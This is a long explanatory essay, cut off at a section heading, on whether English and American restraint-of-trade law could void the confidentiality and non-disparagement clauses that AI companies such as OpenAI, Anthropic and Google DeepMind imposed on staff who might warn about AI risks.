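# Can the law on employee restraints void the confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses that silence AI safety staff?

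## The clauses AI companies have used

Employment contracts often include a promise to keep the employer's information secret, not to criticise the employer, or not to tell anyone that the agreement exists. Employers in most industries use such terms, and many lawyers consider them routine. The terms have caused public dispute at the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because some of the people who sign them study the technology's dangers and know things about it that regulators and the public do not.

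English and American courts have long refused to enforce some of the promises employees make about what they will do after leaving a job. The usual example is the non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a rival for a set period. A court will hold a former employee to a non-compete only if the employer can justify it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, has used such clauses. Nando de Freitas, a researcher who had left DeepMind for Microsoft, complained that DeepMind staff wrote to him every week asking how to escape their notice periods and non-competes (Tom's Hardware, *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*). Whether the same body of law can free a researcher from a promise of silence depends first on what the researcher has promised.

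### What employees promise, and when

A confidentiality clause, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, is a promise not to disclose information. It nearly always covers trade secrets, which are information that a business keeps secret and whose disclosure would do it real harm. The law protects trade secrets after the job ends, even without a written promise. Most clauses also cover internal discussions, test results, staffing and plans. The unpublished weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system) are clearly a trade secret, but the fact that managers cut short a round of safety testing to meet a launch date is much less clearly one.

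A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the employer. Defamation law gives a company a remedy only for false statements, but a typical non-disparagement clause also covers true statements and honest opinions, even if they reveal no secrets. A former employee may break the promise by repeating in an interview criticism that newspapers have already published.

The third kind of clause requires the agreement itself to be kept secret. This mainly affects outsiders, who cannot tell whether a former employee is quiet because she has no complaints or because she signed an agreement. It also makes it hard for colleagues to compare terms and for journalists to find out how common those terms are.

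People often confuse confidentiality clauses with non-disparagement clauses. The A.V. Club's headline *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* refers to an NDA, although the researchers wanted a ban on criticism removed. The difference matters in law because an employer's reasons for keeping information from competitors don't obviously justify stopping a former employee from criticizing the company.

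Employees make these promises at different times, and the timing affects how much choice they have. A new employee signs as a condition of getting the job, before she knows what there might be to criticise. An employee who signs when she leaves usually does so in a severance or exit agreement, giving up legal claims and promising to keep quiet in return for money. She does not owe the company any new promises, so it normally has to pay for them. A settlement agreement, which ends a dispute such as an unfair dismissal claim, works in much the same way, except that the employee has a claim to bargain with and more often has a lawyer.

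These clauses particularly affect AI safety staff because of their work and how they are paid. These staff test unreleased models and know how much time and computing power a company actually gives to safety. Much of what worries them is legal, so a duty or right to report crimes may not help. A safety warning is also almost inherently disparaging, because saying that a former employer released a model without adequate testing harms its reputation. And much of their pay often comes as equity (shares or rights that resemble shares), which the company can threaten to withhold.

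### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, then a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an exit agreement that contained all three promises. Piper wrote, in a passage reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, that the agreement forbade former staff from ever criticising the company, and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would break it. Employees who declined to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which is equity they had already earned by working at the company long enough. OpenAI's equity consisted of units that entitled the holder to a share of the company's profits, and Piper thought a typical holding was likely worth millions of dollars.

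Companies usually offer departing employees new money in return for their silence. Under this arrangement, OpenAI could instead threaten to take away pay that employees had already earned. Lawyers call this kind of term a forfeiture clause, under which an employee who breaks a promise loses money or shares without the company having to sue. Whether a court would uphold the forfeiture is a separate question from whether it would uphold the promise.

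Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. He refused to sign. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity at stake made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and later told *The New York Times* that it was worth roughly $1.7 million. His refusal left him free to criticise the company and to describe the choice it had given him, which colleagues who had signed could not do.

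The day after Piper's first article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published corporate documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company wide power over former employees' equity, including the power to stop them from selling it. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and that it was removing non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from their existing non-disparagement promises, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

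That exception exists because a company can give up a one-sided promise in its favour on its own, whereas releasing only the employee from a mutual promise would leave the company bound by its half. But people tend to get mutual terms by negotiating, and those with the standing to negotiate are likely to be senior. The exception may therefore have kept silent some of the people with the most to tell, though OpenAI did not publish a count of them.

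The release also applied only to the non-disparagement clauses and left the confidentiality clauses unchanged. Confidentiality was one of the main subjects of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees and two with ties to Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names. The signatories argued that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

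The letter asked AI companies to accept four commitments. A company would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not retaliate for such criticism by withholding vested benefits. It would set up an anonymous channel through which staff could take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent body. It would let current and former staff raise these concerns in public, provided that they protected trade secrets. The fourth and most demanding commitment was not to punish an employee for publishing confidential information about risks if other channels had failed. So even these signatories accepted that companies have secrets worth keeping. They objected to how much the clauses covered and to the absence of any exemption, which lawyers call a carve-out, for warnings. A complaint to the US securities regulator about OpenAI's agreements,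 which became public in July 2024, also focused on what the agreements failed to exempt.

Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and presents itself as especially concerned with safety, faced a similar charge that summer. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked people to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the site that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He conceded that this practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and said the company had begun removing the terms from its standard agreements in June. He added that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce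 it against a person who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company.

McCandlish's assurance was narrow. A former employee who criticised Anthropic's pay or politics would have had to argue that the criticism was really about safety. The assurance was also a statement of the company's intentions, posted on a forum, and did not change the signed agreements. The same difficulty arose on a larger scale in London two years later.

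### Google DeepMind in 2026

The dispute at DeepMind began with Sofia Liguori, an engineer who joined the laboratory in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity through the grid more efficiently, not on safety. She objected to Google's military business: Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with Israel, and a classified agreement with the Pentagon that Google made in April 2026. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, pointed out that this set her apart from the researchers who had been leaving AI companies for fear that the technology might turn against humanity. According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, she wrote to her team, asked for a discussion of Nimbus, which a senior manager refused, and joined more than 600 colleagues in a petition to Google's chief executive.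 She resigned on 20 October 2026.

Liguori then spoke to the press, although her contract barred her for life from criticising the company. She told Breese that she had always been ready to lose her job over her activism, but that the risk of a lawsuit from Google was different. Breese put the market value of Google's parent company at around $3.5 trillion, and a company of that size can afford to bring a case it expects to lose. Liguori still urged others to follow her example. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026), she distinguished between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries", which fairly describes the problem facing anyone who has signed a clause that may not be enforceable.

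She also made the contract public. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, described its non-disparagement clause as a lifelong ban on sharing negative opinions about DeepMind, and reported that Liguori had concluded from her own research that no other leading AI laboratory has one so restrictive. That may well be true in 2026, but it would not have been in early 2024, when OpenAI's exit agreement also imposed a lifelong ban and put the employee's equity at risk.

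Liguori was one of two DeepMind researchers who resigned over military work that October. *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the departures prompted colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts, where they found the same clause. The argument then widened from weapons to safety. On 3 November 2026 *The Washington Post* published an account of the staff's protest. It had examined an employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) draws on that account to describe an internal discussion in which dozens of employees took part and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. Many had signed it as a condition of employment. One of the two employees told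 the *Post* that the public deserves to know about a technology changing so fast, and that people often learn of its harms only when staff speak out.

In response, a Google executive told staff in Britain that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise Google after leaving, and the company dropped the restriction from new employees' contracts. The A.V. Club's article quoted a spokesperson as saying that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Breese presented the announcement as a retreat, and it was plainly good news for Liguori, but the wording of the contracts her colleagues had already signed had not changed.

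The staff wanted the clause removed from existing contracts because an executive's assurance left them unsure whether they could speak, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). An employee who asked not to be named argued that a clause Google could not enforce would serve only to "intimidate people".

The staff have the stronger legal argument in this exchange. An announcement that a company will not enforce a term is weaker than an amendment that deletes it. English courts will sometimes hold a party to such an assurance if someone has relied on it and it would be unfair to go back on it. But the party can often restore its rights by giving reasonable notice, and an employee would need a lawyer to tell her whether she was protected. New managers may also take a different view from the executive who spoke in November.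 And the assurance covered only people who had left, not a researcher who wants to raise the alarm while keeping her job.

Google may go further and amend existing contracts retroactively. Steinhorn reported on 1 December 2026 that the company was looking to do this, and credited Liguori's campaign, but she cited no statement by Google. DeepMind's London staff, about 1,200 people, were meanwhile preparing to vote on whether a union should bargain for them. A union could in principle ask DeepMind to remove the clause. But according to Steinhorn, DeepMind's position is that the union may negotiate only over matters such as holiday, pay and hours. If that is right, the company could decline to discuss the clause.

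### A specimen contract

The real agreements differ from one another, and their exact words matter a great deal in court. An invented contract, harsher than most, makes it easier to see what each rule of law does. It has four clauses:

1. "The Employee shall not at any time disclose any information about the Company's business, research, products, finances or trade secrets."
2. "The Employee shall not at any time make any true or false statement that disparages the Company."
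3. "The Employee shall not disclose the existence of this agreement."
4. "On any breach the Employee forfeits all vested equity."

Clause 1 is the broadest kind of confidentiality clause. It treats trade secrets the same as any other fact about the company, including facts that anyone can look up. Clause 2 resembles the lifelong bans on criticism at OpenAI and DeepMind, but it states explicitly what such bans usually leave implicit, that even true criticism is forbidden. Clauses 3 and 4 follow the 2024 OpenAI agreement. The words "at any time" in the first two clauses bind the employee during the job and for the rest of her life. The contract has no exceptions, so on its face it forbids a safety researcher to tell a regulator about a dangerous model, and she could lose all the equity she has earned over a single conversation with that regulator.

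### Void, unenforceable and unlawful

A restraint of trade is a contract term that limits a person's freedom to work or do business. Under the common law, which judges have developed case by case, such a term is void unless it is reasonable. For an employee, this broadly means that the term must protect a legitimate interest of the employer and go no further than that interest requires. When the term limits what an employee may do after leaving, lawyers call it a restrictive covenant. A non-compete clause is clearly a restraint of trade, but a promise of silence fits the definition less clearly, because a researcher who may not criticise Google can still take a job with any of its rivals. But a person who earns her living by assessing the risks of AI systems loses some of her freedom to practise her trade if she may never say anything unfavourable about one of the largest companies that make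 them.

People who say that an NDA "isn't legal" may mean that it is void, partly void or unenforceable. A void clause gives neither side any rights or duties. A clause can also be void only in part. For example, a British statute, the Employment Rights Act 1996, makes a promise of silence void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making certain reports of wrongdoing or danger. If a clause is unenforceable, a court will not award the employer damages for a breach or order the employee to keep quiet. Judges have described unreasonable restraints of trade as both void and unenforceable, and the result is usually the same for an employee whom the company is suing.

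If a clause is unlawful to impose, an employer breaks the law by putting it in a contract, and may face a penalty even if it never tries to rely on it. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has treated most non-compete clauses this way since January 2024. Before then, these clauses were void there, but an employer risked much less by keeping them in its contracts.

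The common law on restraint of trade only gives an employee a defence if the company sues. It does not penalise a company for using a term that no court would uphold. Even if an English court would refuse to enforce DeepMind's clause, Google would commit no wrong under this doctrine by leaving it in the contracts of people who had already signed. Those people would still have to decide whether to trust a lawyer's opinion that they could ignore the clause.

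## How courts test a restraint on a former employee

When a company sues a former employee for breaking a promise, she may argue that the promise was an unreasonable restraint of trade. English judges have heard this defence for six centuries, mostly from people who wanted to keep practising a trade. The test that emerged from those disputes is fairly settled, but it is much less clear that a court would apply it to a promise of silence.

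### From a flat ban to a test of reasonableness

In the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Tillman v Egon Zehnder Ltd*, Lord Wilson (2019) traced the rule back to 1414, when a plaintiff sued John Dyer, a dyer, for breaking a promise not to work at his trade for six months. Dyer argued that he had kept the promise. The judge thought he should also have argued that it was void, and added that if the plaintiff had been in court, he would have gone to prison until he paid the King a fine. The courts still allowed no exceptions in 1601, when they refused to enforce a man's promise to pay £20 if his son worked as a haberdasher in Canterbury or Rochester within three years.

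This strict rule got in the way of trade. The buyer of a shop had no protection if the seller opened another one next door, and a master had none if his former apprentice became a rival. Judges began to relax the rule in the seventeenth century, and *Mitchel v Reynolds* (1711) set out the relaxed version in a form that lasted. A baker had transferred the lease of his bakery in Holborn for five years and promised not to bake elsewhere in Holborn during that time. Chief Justice Parker held that courts should presume every restraint invalid, but that the presumption could be rebutted. He enforced the baker's promise because it covered one district and lasted no longer than the lease. He also thought that a restraint covering the whole of England could never be valid, since a London tradesman had no reason to care what another did in Newcastle.

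That last point was out of date by 1894. In *Nordenfelt v Maxim Nordenfelt*, the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld a promise by the seller of an arms business not to make guns or ammunition anywhere in the world for 25 years. Lord Macnaghten said that a restraint is void unless it is reasonable in the interests of the parties and of the public, and courts still use his restatement of the rule.

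Nordenfelt had sold a business, and the buyer had paid him for its goodwill. In *Herbert Morris Ltd v Saxelby* (1916), the House of Lords explained why an employee is in a different position. Saxelby, an engineer, had promised a maker of lifting machinery that he would not work in the same line anywhere in the United Kingdom for seven years after leaving. The Lords refused to enforce the promise. Lord Parker reasoned that every business must accept competition, including from its former employees, so an employer that bans it is trying to gain an advantage rather than protect something it already has. He could find no case in which a court had upheld such a ban merely to prevent competition. Courts had done so only where the employee might exploit the employer's customers or trade secrets.

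Lord Shaw put the same distinction in terms of property. Trade secrets and the names of customers belong to the employer, while skill and mental ability belong to the employee, even if she acquired them at work. A safety researcher can therefore take her ability to judge whether a test of an AI model is any good with her when she leaves.

### The questions a court asks

A modern English court works through five questions:

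1. Does the restraint of trade doctrine apply to the promise at all?
2. What does the clause mean?
3. What legitimate interest of the employer does it protect?
4. Is it wider than that interest reasonably needs?
5. Is it contrary to the public interest?

In most employment cases nobody disputes that the doctrine applies, because the clause is a non-compete or something close to it. A typical example is the High Court's judgment in *Kau Media Group Limited v Thomas Hart* (Hyam, 2025). Hart managed client accounts at Kau Media, a digital marketing agency, on a starting salary of £38,000. One of his clients, a network of dental practices, set up its own company to bring its marketing in house. When Hart said he was leaving, the agency offered him £100,000 to stay. He went to the network's new company instead, and the agency sued to enforce two clauses in his contract. One barred him for six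 months from working for a competing business, and the other barred him for a year from dealing with clients he had looked after. The court refused to enforce either.

The non-compete failed on three grounds. Hyam first found that the new employer was not "in competition with" the agency, because it worked almost entirely for a network that had already left the market. That was enough to defeat the claim, but he also considered whether the clause was justified. The agency said it was protecting confidential information, but most of what Hart knew was either general know-how or information about the dental network, which the network already had. The agency had also left him with full access to its data after he announced his departure, which suggested that he had few real secrets to take. Finally, the clause was too wide. Hart had worked for clients in several industries, so it could have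 kept him out of almost any digital marketing agency that served one of them.

#### Meaning

Judges interpret the clause before they ask whether it is reasonable, and their interpretation can decide the case. Tillman, a senior recruiter of executives, had agreed that for six months after leaving she would not "engage or be concerned or interested in" certain competing businesses. She argued that a person who owns a single share in a company is "interested" in it, so the clause was too wide. She had no plans to buy shares, but both sides agreed that this was irrelevant, because what mattered was how much the clause prohibited.

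Tillman's former employer replied that the court should read the clause in a way that made it valid. Judges sometimes do this, but Lord Wilson held that the alternative meaning must be realistic. The company's barrister struggled to say what "interested" could mean if it did not cover shares. Tillman won the point, but the court struck out the offending words and upheld the rest of the clause.

A company could argue that "any information" in clause 1 of the specimen contract means any confidential information. The argument is not hopeless, but the clause lists trade secrets separately, which suggests that the other items are meant to cover more than trade secrets. Clause 2 leaves no room for a similar argument, because a ban on "any true or false statement" cannot realistically mean a ban on false statements only.

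#### Legitimate interest and width

Hyam quoted an earlier judgment that lists the interests an employer may protect with a restraint: its connections with customers and suppliers, its trade secrets and similarly sensitive information, and the stability of its workforce. The employer has to identify the interest and prove it with evidence. A general assertion that the employee knows confidential things is not enough, and an employer that pleads its interest vaguely often loses the case.

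If the employer has a legitimate interest, the restraint must go no further than is reasonably necessary to protect it. Judges look at how long the restraint lasts, where it applies and which activities it covers, and they ask whether a milder clause would have been enough. An employer worried about losing customers, for example, can usually protect itself by forbidding a former employee to approach them, without keeping her out of the industry. But a wider clause can be justified if the narrower one would be too hard to police. Courts have accepted some short non-competes for this reason, because an employer can rarely prove that a former employee has used a secret she remembers.

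One of the agency's directors testified that it might be unreasonable to stop Hart from joining a large agency with clients in many industries, and said he would enforce the clause only against someone going to a small, direct competitor. Hyam treated this as fatal to the clause, since the contract contained no such limit. Google and Anthropic have also said that they will not use their non-disparagement clauses as fully as the wording allows. On Hyam's reasoning, such an assurance does not narrow the clause, and a former employee could cite it as evidence that the company never needed a clause that broad. The company would answer that it was being generous and had admitted nothing, which might persuade a judge. The agency's director made his concession as a witness under questioning, so it was harder to explain away.

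#### The date of signing

The court judges the clause as it stood when the parties made the contract, so later events cannot change whether it is valid. The leading modern authority is *Harcus Sinclair LLP and another v Your Lawyers Ltd* (Briggs, Hamblen and Burrows, 2021), a Supreme Court decision in a dispute between two law firms.

The law firm Your Lawyers was preparing a group claim against Volkswagen over diesel emissions. It gave its papers to Harcus Sinclair, a firm with more experience of such claims, under a non-disclosure agreement. One sentence barred Harcus Sinclair from acting for any other group of claimants in the case for six years. The firms worked together informally for some months but never signed an agreement to collaborate, and Harcus Sinclair went on to recruit its own claimants. The Court of Appeal held that Your Lawyers could protect only the confidentiality of its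 papers, because the contract did not mention any other interest. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a judge may also consider what both sides intended or expected when they made the contract, even if neither had promised it. Your Lawyers therefore had a legitimate interest in stopping a collaborator from setting up a rival claim, and the six-year ban was reasonable.

The same approach applies to employees. The Supreme Court approved the reasoning of earlier judges who had let employers rely on promotions that both sides hoped for at the time of hiring. So if an AI company hires a junior engineer whom both sides expect to move on to sensitive work, it can justify a wider clause than her first job would need. An exit agreement is judged as of the date it is made, when the company already knows what the employee has worked on, so the company has less excuse for a clause that covers everything.

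The rule can also hurt employees. A promise that was reasonable in 2019 does not become void because the technology has since become more dangerous. Such changes may still affect the remedy, because a judge who finds a clause valid decides separately whether to grant an injunction (an order to obey it), based on the facts at the time of trial.

#### What the employee got in return

Under *Harcus Sinclair*, the restraint must also be commensurate with the benefits received by the person who gave the promise. Courts consider this together with width when deciding whether the clause is reasonable between the parties. The Supreme Court counted expected benefits as well as promised ones. It cited an old case where a court had taken account of a waiter's tips, and it accepted that access to a potentially lucrative group claim was a fair return for Harcus Sinclair's promise.

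Your Lawyers argued that this requirement does not exist, at least between parties of equal bargaining power. The court did not need to decide, so the point remains open. It hardly matters for employees, who seldom have equal bargaining power, and Hyam applied the requirement to an employment contract.

High pay may work against AI researchers who challenge a restraint, because a company can argue that a large salary and equity grant paid them well for accepting it. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement would have been harder to defend on this ground, because a person who keeps equity that has already vested has not obviously received a benefit. OpenAI's best answer would have been that its earlier corporate documents had always made the equity conditional, and the court would then have had to examine those documents too.

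#### Who has to prove what

The employer must prove that the clause is reasonable between the parties, which covers the legitimate interest, the width and, if required, the match between restraint and benefit. If the employer fails on any of these, the employee wins without having to prove anything. Otherwise, the employee must prove that the clause is contrary to the public interest.

Under *Harcus Sinclair*, a researcher who argues that the public needs to hear her warning should expect to have to prove it. A sentence in *Kau Media* seems to put every burden on the employer, but Hyam was describing stages that did not include a separate question about the public interest, and *Harcus Sinclair* comes from a higher court. The researcher will be in a much stronger position if the company has already failed to show why it needed her silence.

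### Does the doctrine apply to a promise of silence?

The company has to show that the clause is reasonable only if the doctrine applies. Otherwise, it can enforce the clause like any other contract term, and the employee has to look for protection elsewhere, such as in the whistleblowing statutes.

#### The mah-jong example

Tillman's former employer argued that the doctrine did not cover a ban on holding shares. To show that some promises must fall outside the doctrine, it gave the extreme example of Tillman agreeing not to play mah-jong for six months after leaving. That would restrict a former employee, but nobody would call it a restraint of trade.

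Lord Wilson decided that the ban on shares was part of the restraint on Tillman's work, but did not say how a court should treat the mah-jong example. Companies often require senior executives to hold shares or pay them partly in shares, so a ban on owning any would close some jobs to her. He also noted that Tillman had to acknowledge in the contract that all of its covenants were fair and reasonable, which made little sense unless the law required them to be. He adopted what an earlier judge had called a "broad, practical, rule of reason approach" to the scope of the doctrine. That phrase came from a case about the footballer Wayne Rooney, in which the Court of Appeal held that the doctrine protected the sale of his image rights as a trade, although his main occupation was playing football.

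A promise of silence can be closer to the mah-jong example or to the ban on shares, depending on who makes it. A researcher who leaves an AI company for an independent organisation that publishes tests of AI models could not do a large part of her new job if she were barred from criticising her former employer. An engineer who works on power grids, as Sofia Liguori did at DeepMind, could have a full career without mentioning Google. The researcher has the better argument that the clause restrains her trade, even if both signed the same words. Because courts judge the clause as of the date it was signed, it would help her to show that the company expected at the time that its safety staff would move on to such work.

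The contract's wording may also help the employee. Some employers list a non-disparagement clause in a schedule of restrictive covenants and have the employee acknowledge that every covenant in it is reasonable. After *Tillman*, such an employer would find it awkward to argue that the clause never had to be reasonable.

An older case, *Vernon v Hallam* (1886), supports the company. The judge held that a promise not to do business under a particular name was not a restraint of trade. The person who made the promise could still run the same business under another name, much as an engineer who may not criticise Google can still work as an engineer.

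#### From petrol stations to a shopping centre

Two later cases address the doctrine's limits more directly, although neither concerned an employee. In *Esso Petroleum Company Ltd v Harper's Garage (Stourport) Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided in 1967 and lawyers usually cite by its 1968 report, a company with two garages had agreed to sell only Esso's petrol, at one for about four and a half years and at the other for 21 years. The company broke both agreements when cheaper petrol came on the market. The Lords held that the doctrine applied to both agreements, upheld the shorter one and refused to enforce the longer.

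Lord Reid pointed out that many contracts limit a person's freedom to trade without being restraints of trade. Anyone who takes a full-time job gives up the freedom to do other work in those hours, and courts have asked employers to justify that only in very unusual circumstances. Most of the judges decided whether a contract needed justifying by asking whether the person had given up a freedom he had before. A garage owner who agrees to sell only one brand of petrol gives up such a freedom, but a tenant whose lease forbids him to open a shop does not, because he had no right to use the land before the lease.

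This test would have helped an employee with a non-disparagement clause a lot, because by signing she lost the freedom to criticise the company that she had shared with everyone else. It would have helped an employee with a confidentiality clause much less. She resembles the tenant, because she had no access to the company's information until it hired her.

The UK Supreme Court abandoned the test in *Peninsula Securities Ltd v Dunnes Stores (Bangor) Ltd* (2020). In June 2021 the High Court, in *Credico Marketing Ltd v Lambert*, treated that decision as the leading authority on whether the restraint of trade doctrine applies at all. *Peninsula* concerned a shopping centre in Londonderry. To attract Dunnes, a well-known retailer, the developer had given it a 999-year lease and promised not to allow another large food or textile shop on the site. Decades later the centre was struggling, and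 the developer's company argued that the promise was a restraint of trade.

Lord Wilson (2020), who gave the main judgment, saw no public policy reason for the doctrine to depend on whether someone had given up an earlier freedom. He quoted an example from the legal scholar J. D. Heydon. Under the old test, the doctrine would apply if all the landowners in Yorkshire agreed not to trade on their land. But if one person bought all the land and promised each seller not to trade on it, those promises would fall outside the doctrine and be enforceable, even though the harm to the public would be the same.

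The court replaced the old test with one that Lord Wilberforce had proposed in *Esso*. A covenant over land falls outside the doctrine if its type has "passed into the accepted and normal currency" of commercial life. Promises to protect a shopping centre's main tenant from competition had long been normal in the United Kingdom and Canada, so the doctrine did not apply.

#### How the new test might treat silence

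A company defending a confidentiality clause would like this test, because employers of every kind use such clauses and few people object to them in principle. In *Harcus Sinclair* the parties disputed only the one sentence that barred the firm from acting for other claimants, and the Court of Appeal described the rest of the agreement as "otherwise unobjectionable".

But a term does not escape the doctrine just because it is common. Almost all employers in some industries use non-competes, and the doctrine still applies to them. In *Esso*, the House of Lords applied it to exclusive agreements between petrol stations and oil companies, although about 35,000 of Britain's 36,000 stations had one. Lord Wilberforce explained that the agreements were too recent and too varied to have won general acceptance. One could say the same of a lifelong ban on criticism in an ordinary employment contract.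 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all dropped or begun dropping such terms from their standard documents, so an AI company would have trouble arguing that they are generally accepted. It would do better with a non-disparagement clause in a settlement agreement, where these terms have a longer history and the employee has usually had legal advice.

The new test's reach beyond land is also uncertain. Lord Wilson framed it as a test for covenants that restrain the use of land, and he accepted that a change in society could bring a type of covenant back within the doctrine. Lord Carnwath agreed with him about the result but was more cautious about expanding the doctrine, which he regarded as an exception to freedom of contract that courts should not extend to new categories without good reason. Yet he also thought that a restriction's practical effect is what matters, and an employee could build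 an argument on that.

The High Court of Australia applied the doctrine to a confidentiality agreement in *Maggbury Pty Ltd v Hafele Australia Pty Ltd* (2001). An inventor had shown its product to a manufacturer, which promised not to use the information. The promise had no time limit and no exception for information that became public, although the inventor had applied for a patent and exhibited the invention at trade fairs. A majority of the court treated the promise as a restraint of trade and refused to enforce it. Critics complained that the ruling put confidentiality agreements at risk and would discourage innovation. *Confidentiality Agreements and the Protection of Trade Secrets* (2005) defended the ruling as correct and as a lesson in drafting such agreements.

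*Maggbury* does not bind an English court, but it is good authority that a clause does not escape the doctrine merely because the parties called it a confidentiality agreement. It helps a safety researcher less than it might seem to, because the manufacturer wanted to trade on the information by making and selling a product, whereas a researcher who wants to tell a journalist about a cancelled safety test is not trading on it.

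The legal scholar William Day's *In Restraint of Restraint of Trade* argues that, in recent English cases, the Supreme Court has narrowed the doctrine at almost every point, including the test for whether it applies and the rules on saving a defective clause. The paper calls the new threshold test "fraught with difficulty" and complains that judges have still not explained what a legitimate interest is. Both criticisms seem fair, and both problems matter more for promises of silence than for non-competes. A non-compete is clearly a restraint of trade, and trade secrets are clearly a legitimate interest. With a ban on criticism, a court would have to decide, with little guidance, whether the doctrine applies and whether a company's wish to avoid criticism counts as a legitimate interest.

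Under current case law, an English court would probably either find that a normal confidentiality clause falls outside the restraint of trade doctrine or quickly accept it as reasonable. It might well apply the doctrine to a clause so broad that it interferes with the employee's later work. A challenge to a lifelong ban on true criticism is more likely to succeed, especially if the former employee assesses AI systems for a living.

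### The American versions

American courts inherited the English rule, and most states still apply some form of it. They usually start with the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a 1981 summary of the law. Its publisher, the American Law Institute, is a private body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, so courts do not have to follow it, but they often do. Under section 188, a promise not to compete is unreasonable if it is broader than the employer needs to protect a legitimate interest. Even if it is no broader, a court may strike it down if the hardship to the employee and the likely injury to the public outweigh the employer's need.

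Section 188 covers only promises not to compete. The definition in section 186 is wider and includes a promise that would restrict a person "in the exercise of a gainful occupation". A researcher could reasonably argue that a promise of silence fits those words if she could show that it keeps her from working as an evaluator. The argument would be weaker for an employee whose only complaint is that she cannot speak her mind.

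New York's highest court set out its own version of the test in *BDO Seidman v Hirshberg* (1999). A restraint is valid only if it is no greater than the employer's legitimate interest requires, does not impose undue hardship on the employee and does not injure the public. Hirshberg, an accountant, had agreed to pay his firm one and a half times a client's fees from its last year with the firm if he served that client within 18 months of leaving. The court would not let the firm charge him for clients he had never dealt with or had brought to the firm himself, but it allowed the claim for the rest.

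The court tested Hirshberg's contract as a restraint even though it only made him pay and did not forbid him to do anything. This helps an employee whose contract punishes her through her equity, as clause 4 of the specimen does. However, New York courts are more lenient towards some forfeitures when the employee chose to resign.

California has taken a different approach since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract to the extent that it restrains anyone "from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". The law makes exceptions for people who sell a business or leave a partnership, but not for ordinary employees. In *Edwards v Arthur Andersen* (2008), the employer, an accounting firm, asked the state's Supreme Court to allow narrow restraints that left an employee free to do most of his work. The court refused and voided a clause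 that barred Edwards from serving certain clients for 18 months, without asking whether the clause was reasonable.

For an employee in California, the outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether section 16600 applies. The section voids a promise of silence only if the promise restrains her from practising her profession. If it does, the company cannot save the promise by proving a legitimate interest or a modest scope.

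### Non-compete reform in late 2026

Neither country has replaced these rules with a national ban. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule against most non-competes in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect, and the Commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025. State law therefore still decides most cases. In the United Kingdom, the government published a working paper in November 2025 with options that ranged from a limit on the length of non-competes to a complete ban. On 9 October 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the government would legislate. *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026) reported that one aim was to stop the clauses from acting as a "drag on innovation", and *Non-compete clauses which 'trap' workers to be prevented under new law* (James, 2026) quoted Burnham as saying that some companies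 had gone "too far". Lobby groups for finance and consulting soon asked the government to reform the clauses rather than scrap them (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). Experts quoted in Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* found little in the Budget to tell employers what the new restrictions would be. Since the promised law is about non-competes, it may let DeepMind's staff join a rival at once while the common law still decides whether they can criticise DeepMind after they leave.

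## Testing a confidentiality clause

Most restraint of trade cases concern promises not to compete, but in *P14 Medical Ltd v Mahon* (2020) the English High Court applied the test to a confidentiality clause. P14 supplied hospitals with devices for treating chronic pain, including some made by Avanos. In April 2020 Avanos decided to sell directly to hospitals, and it offered a job to Edward Mahon, P14's sales director. He resigned in May and started at Avanos on the next working day, selling essentially the same products in the same territory. P14 asked the court to enforce three covenants that restricted his work for six months and a confidentiality clause that had no time limit.

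Mr Justice Cavanagh thought that P14 would probably succeed at trial on the three covenants but probably fail on the confidentiality clause, because the clause covered too much information. This may be surprising, since a person who has promised secrecy can still work for a competitor.

### What was wrong with the clause

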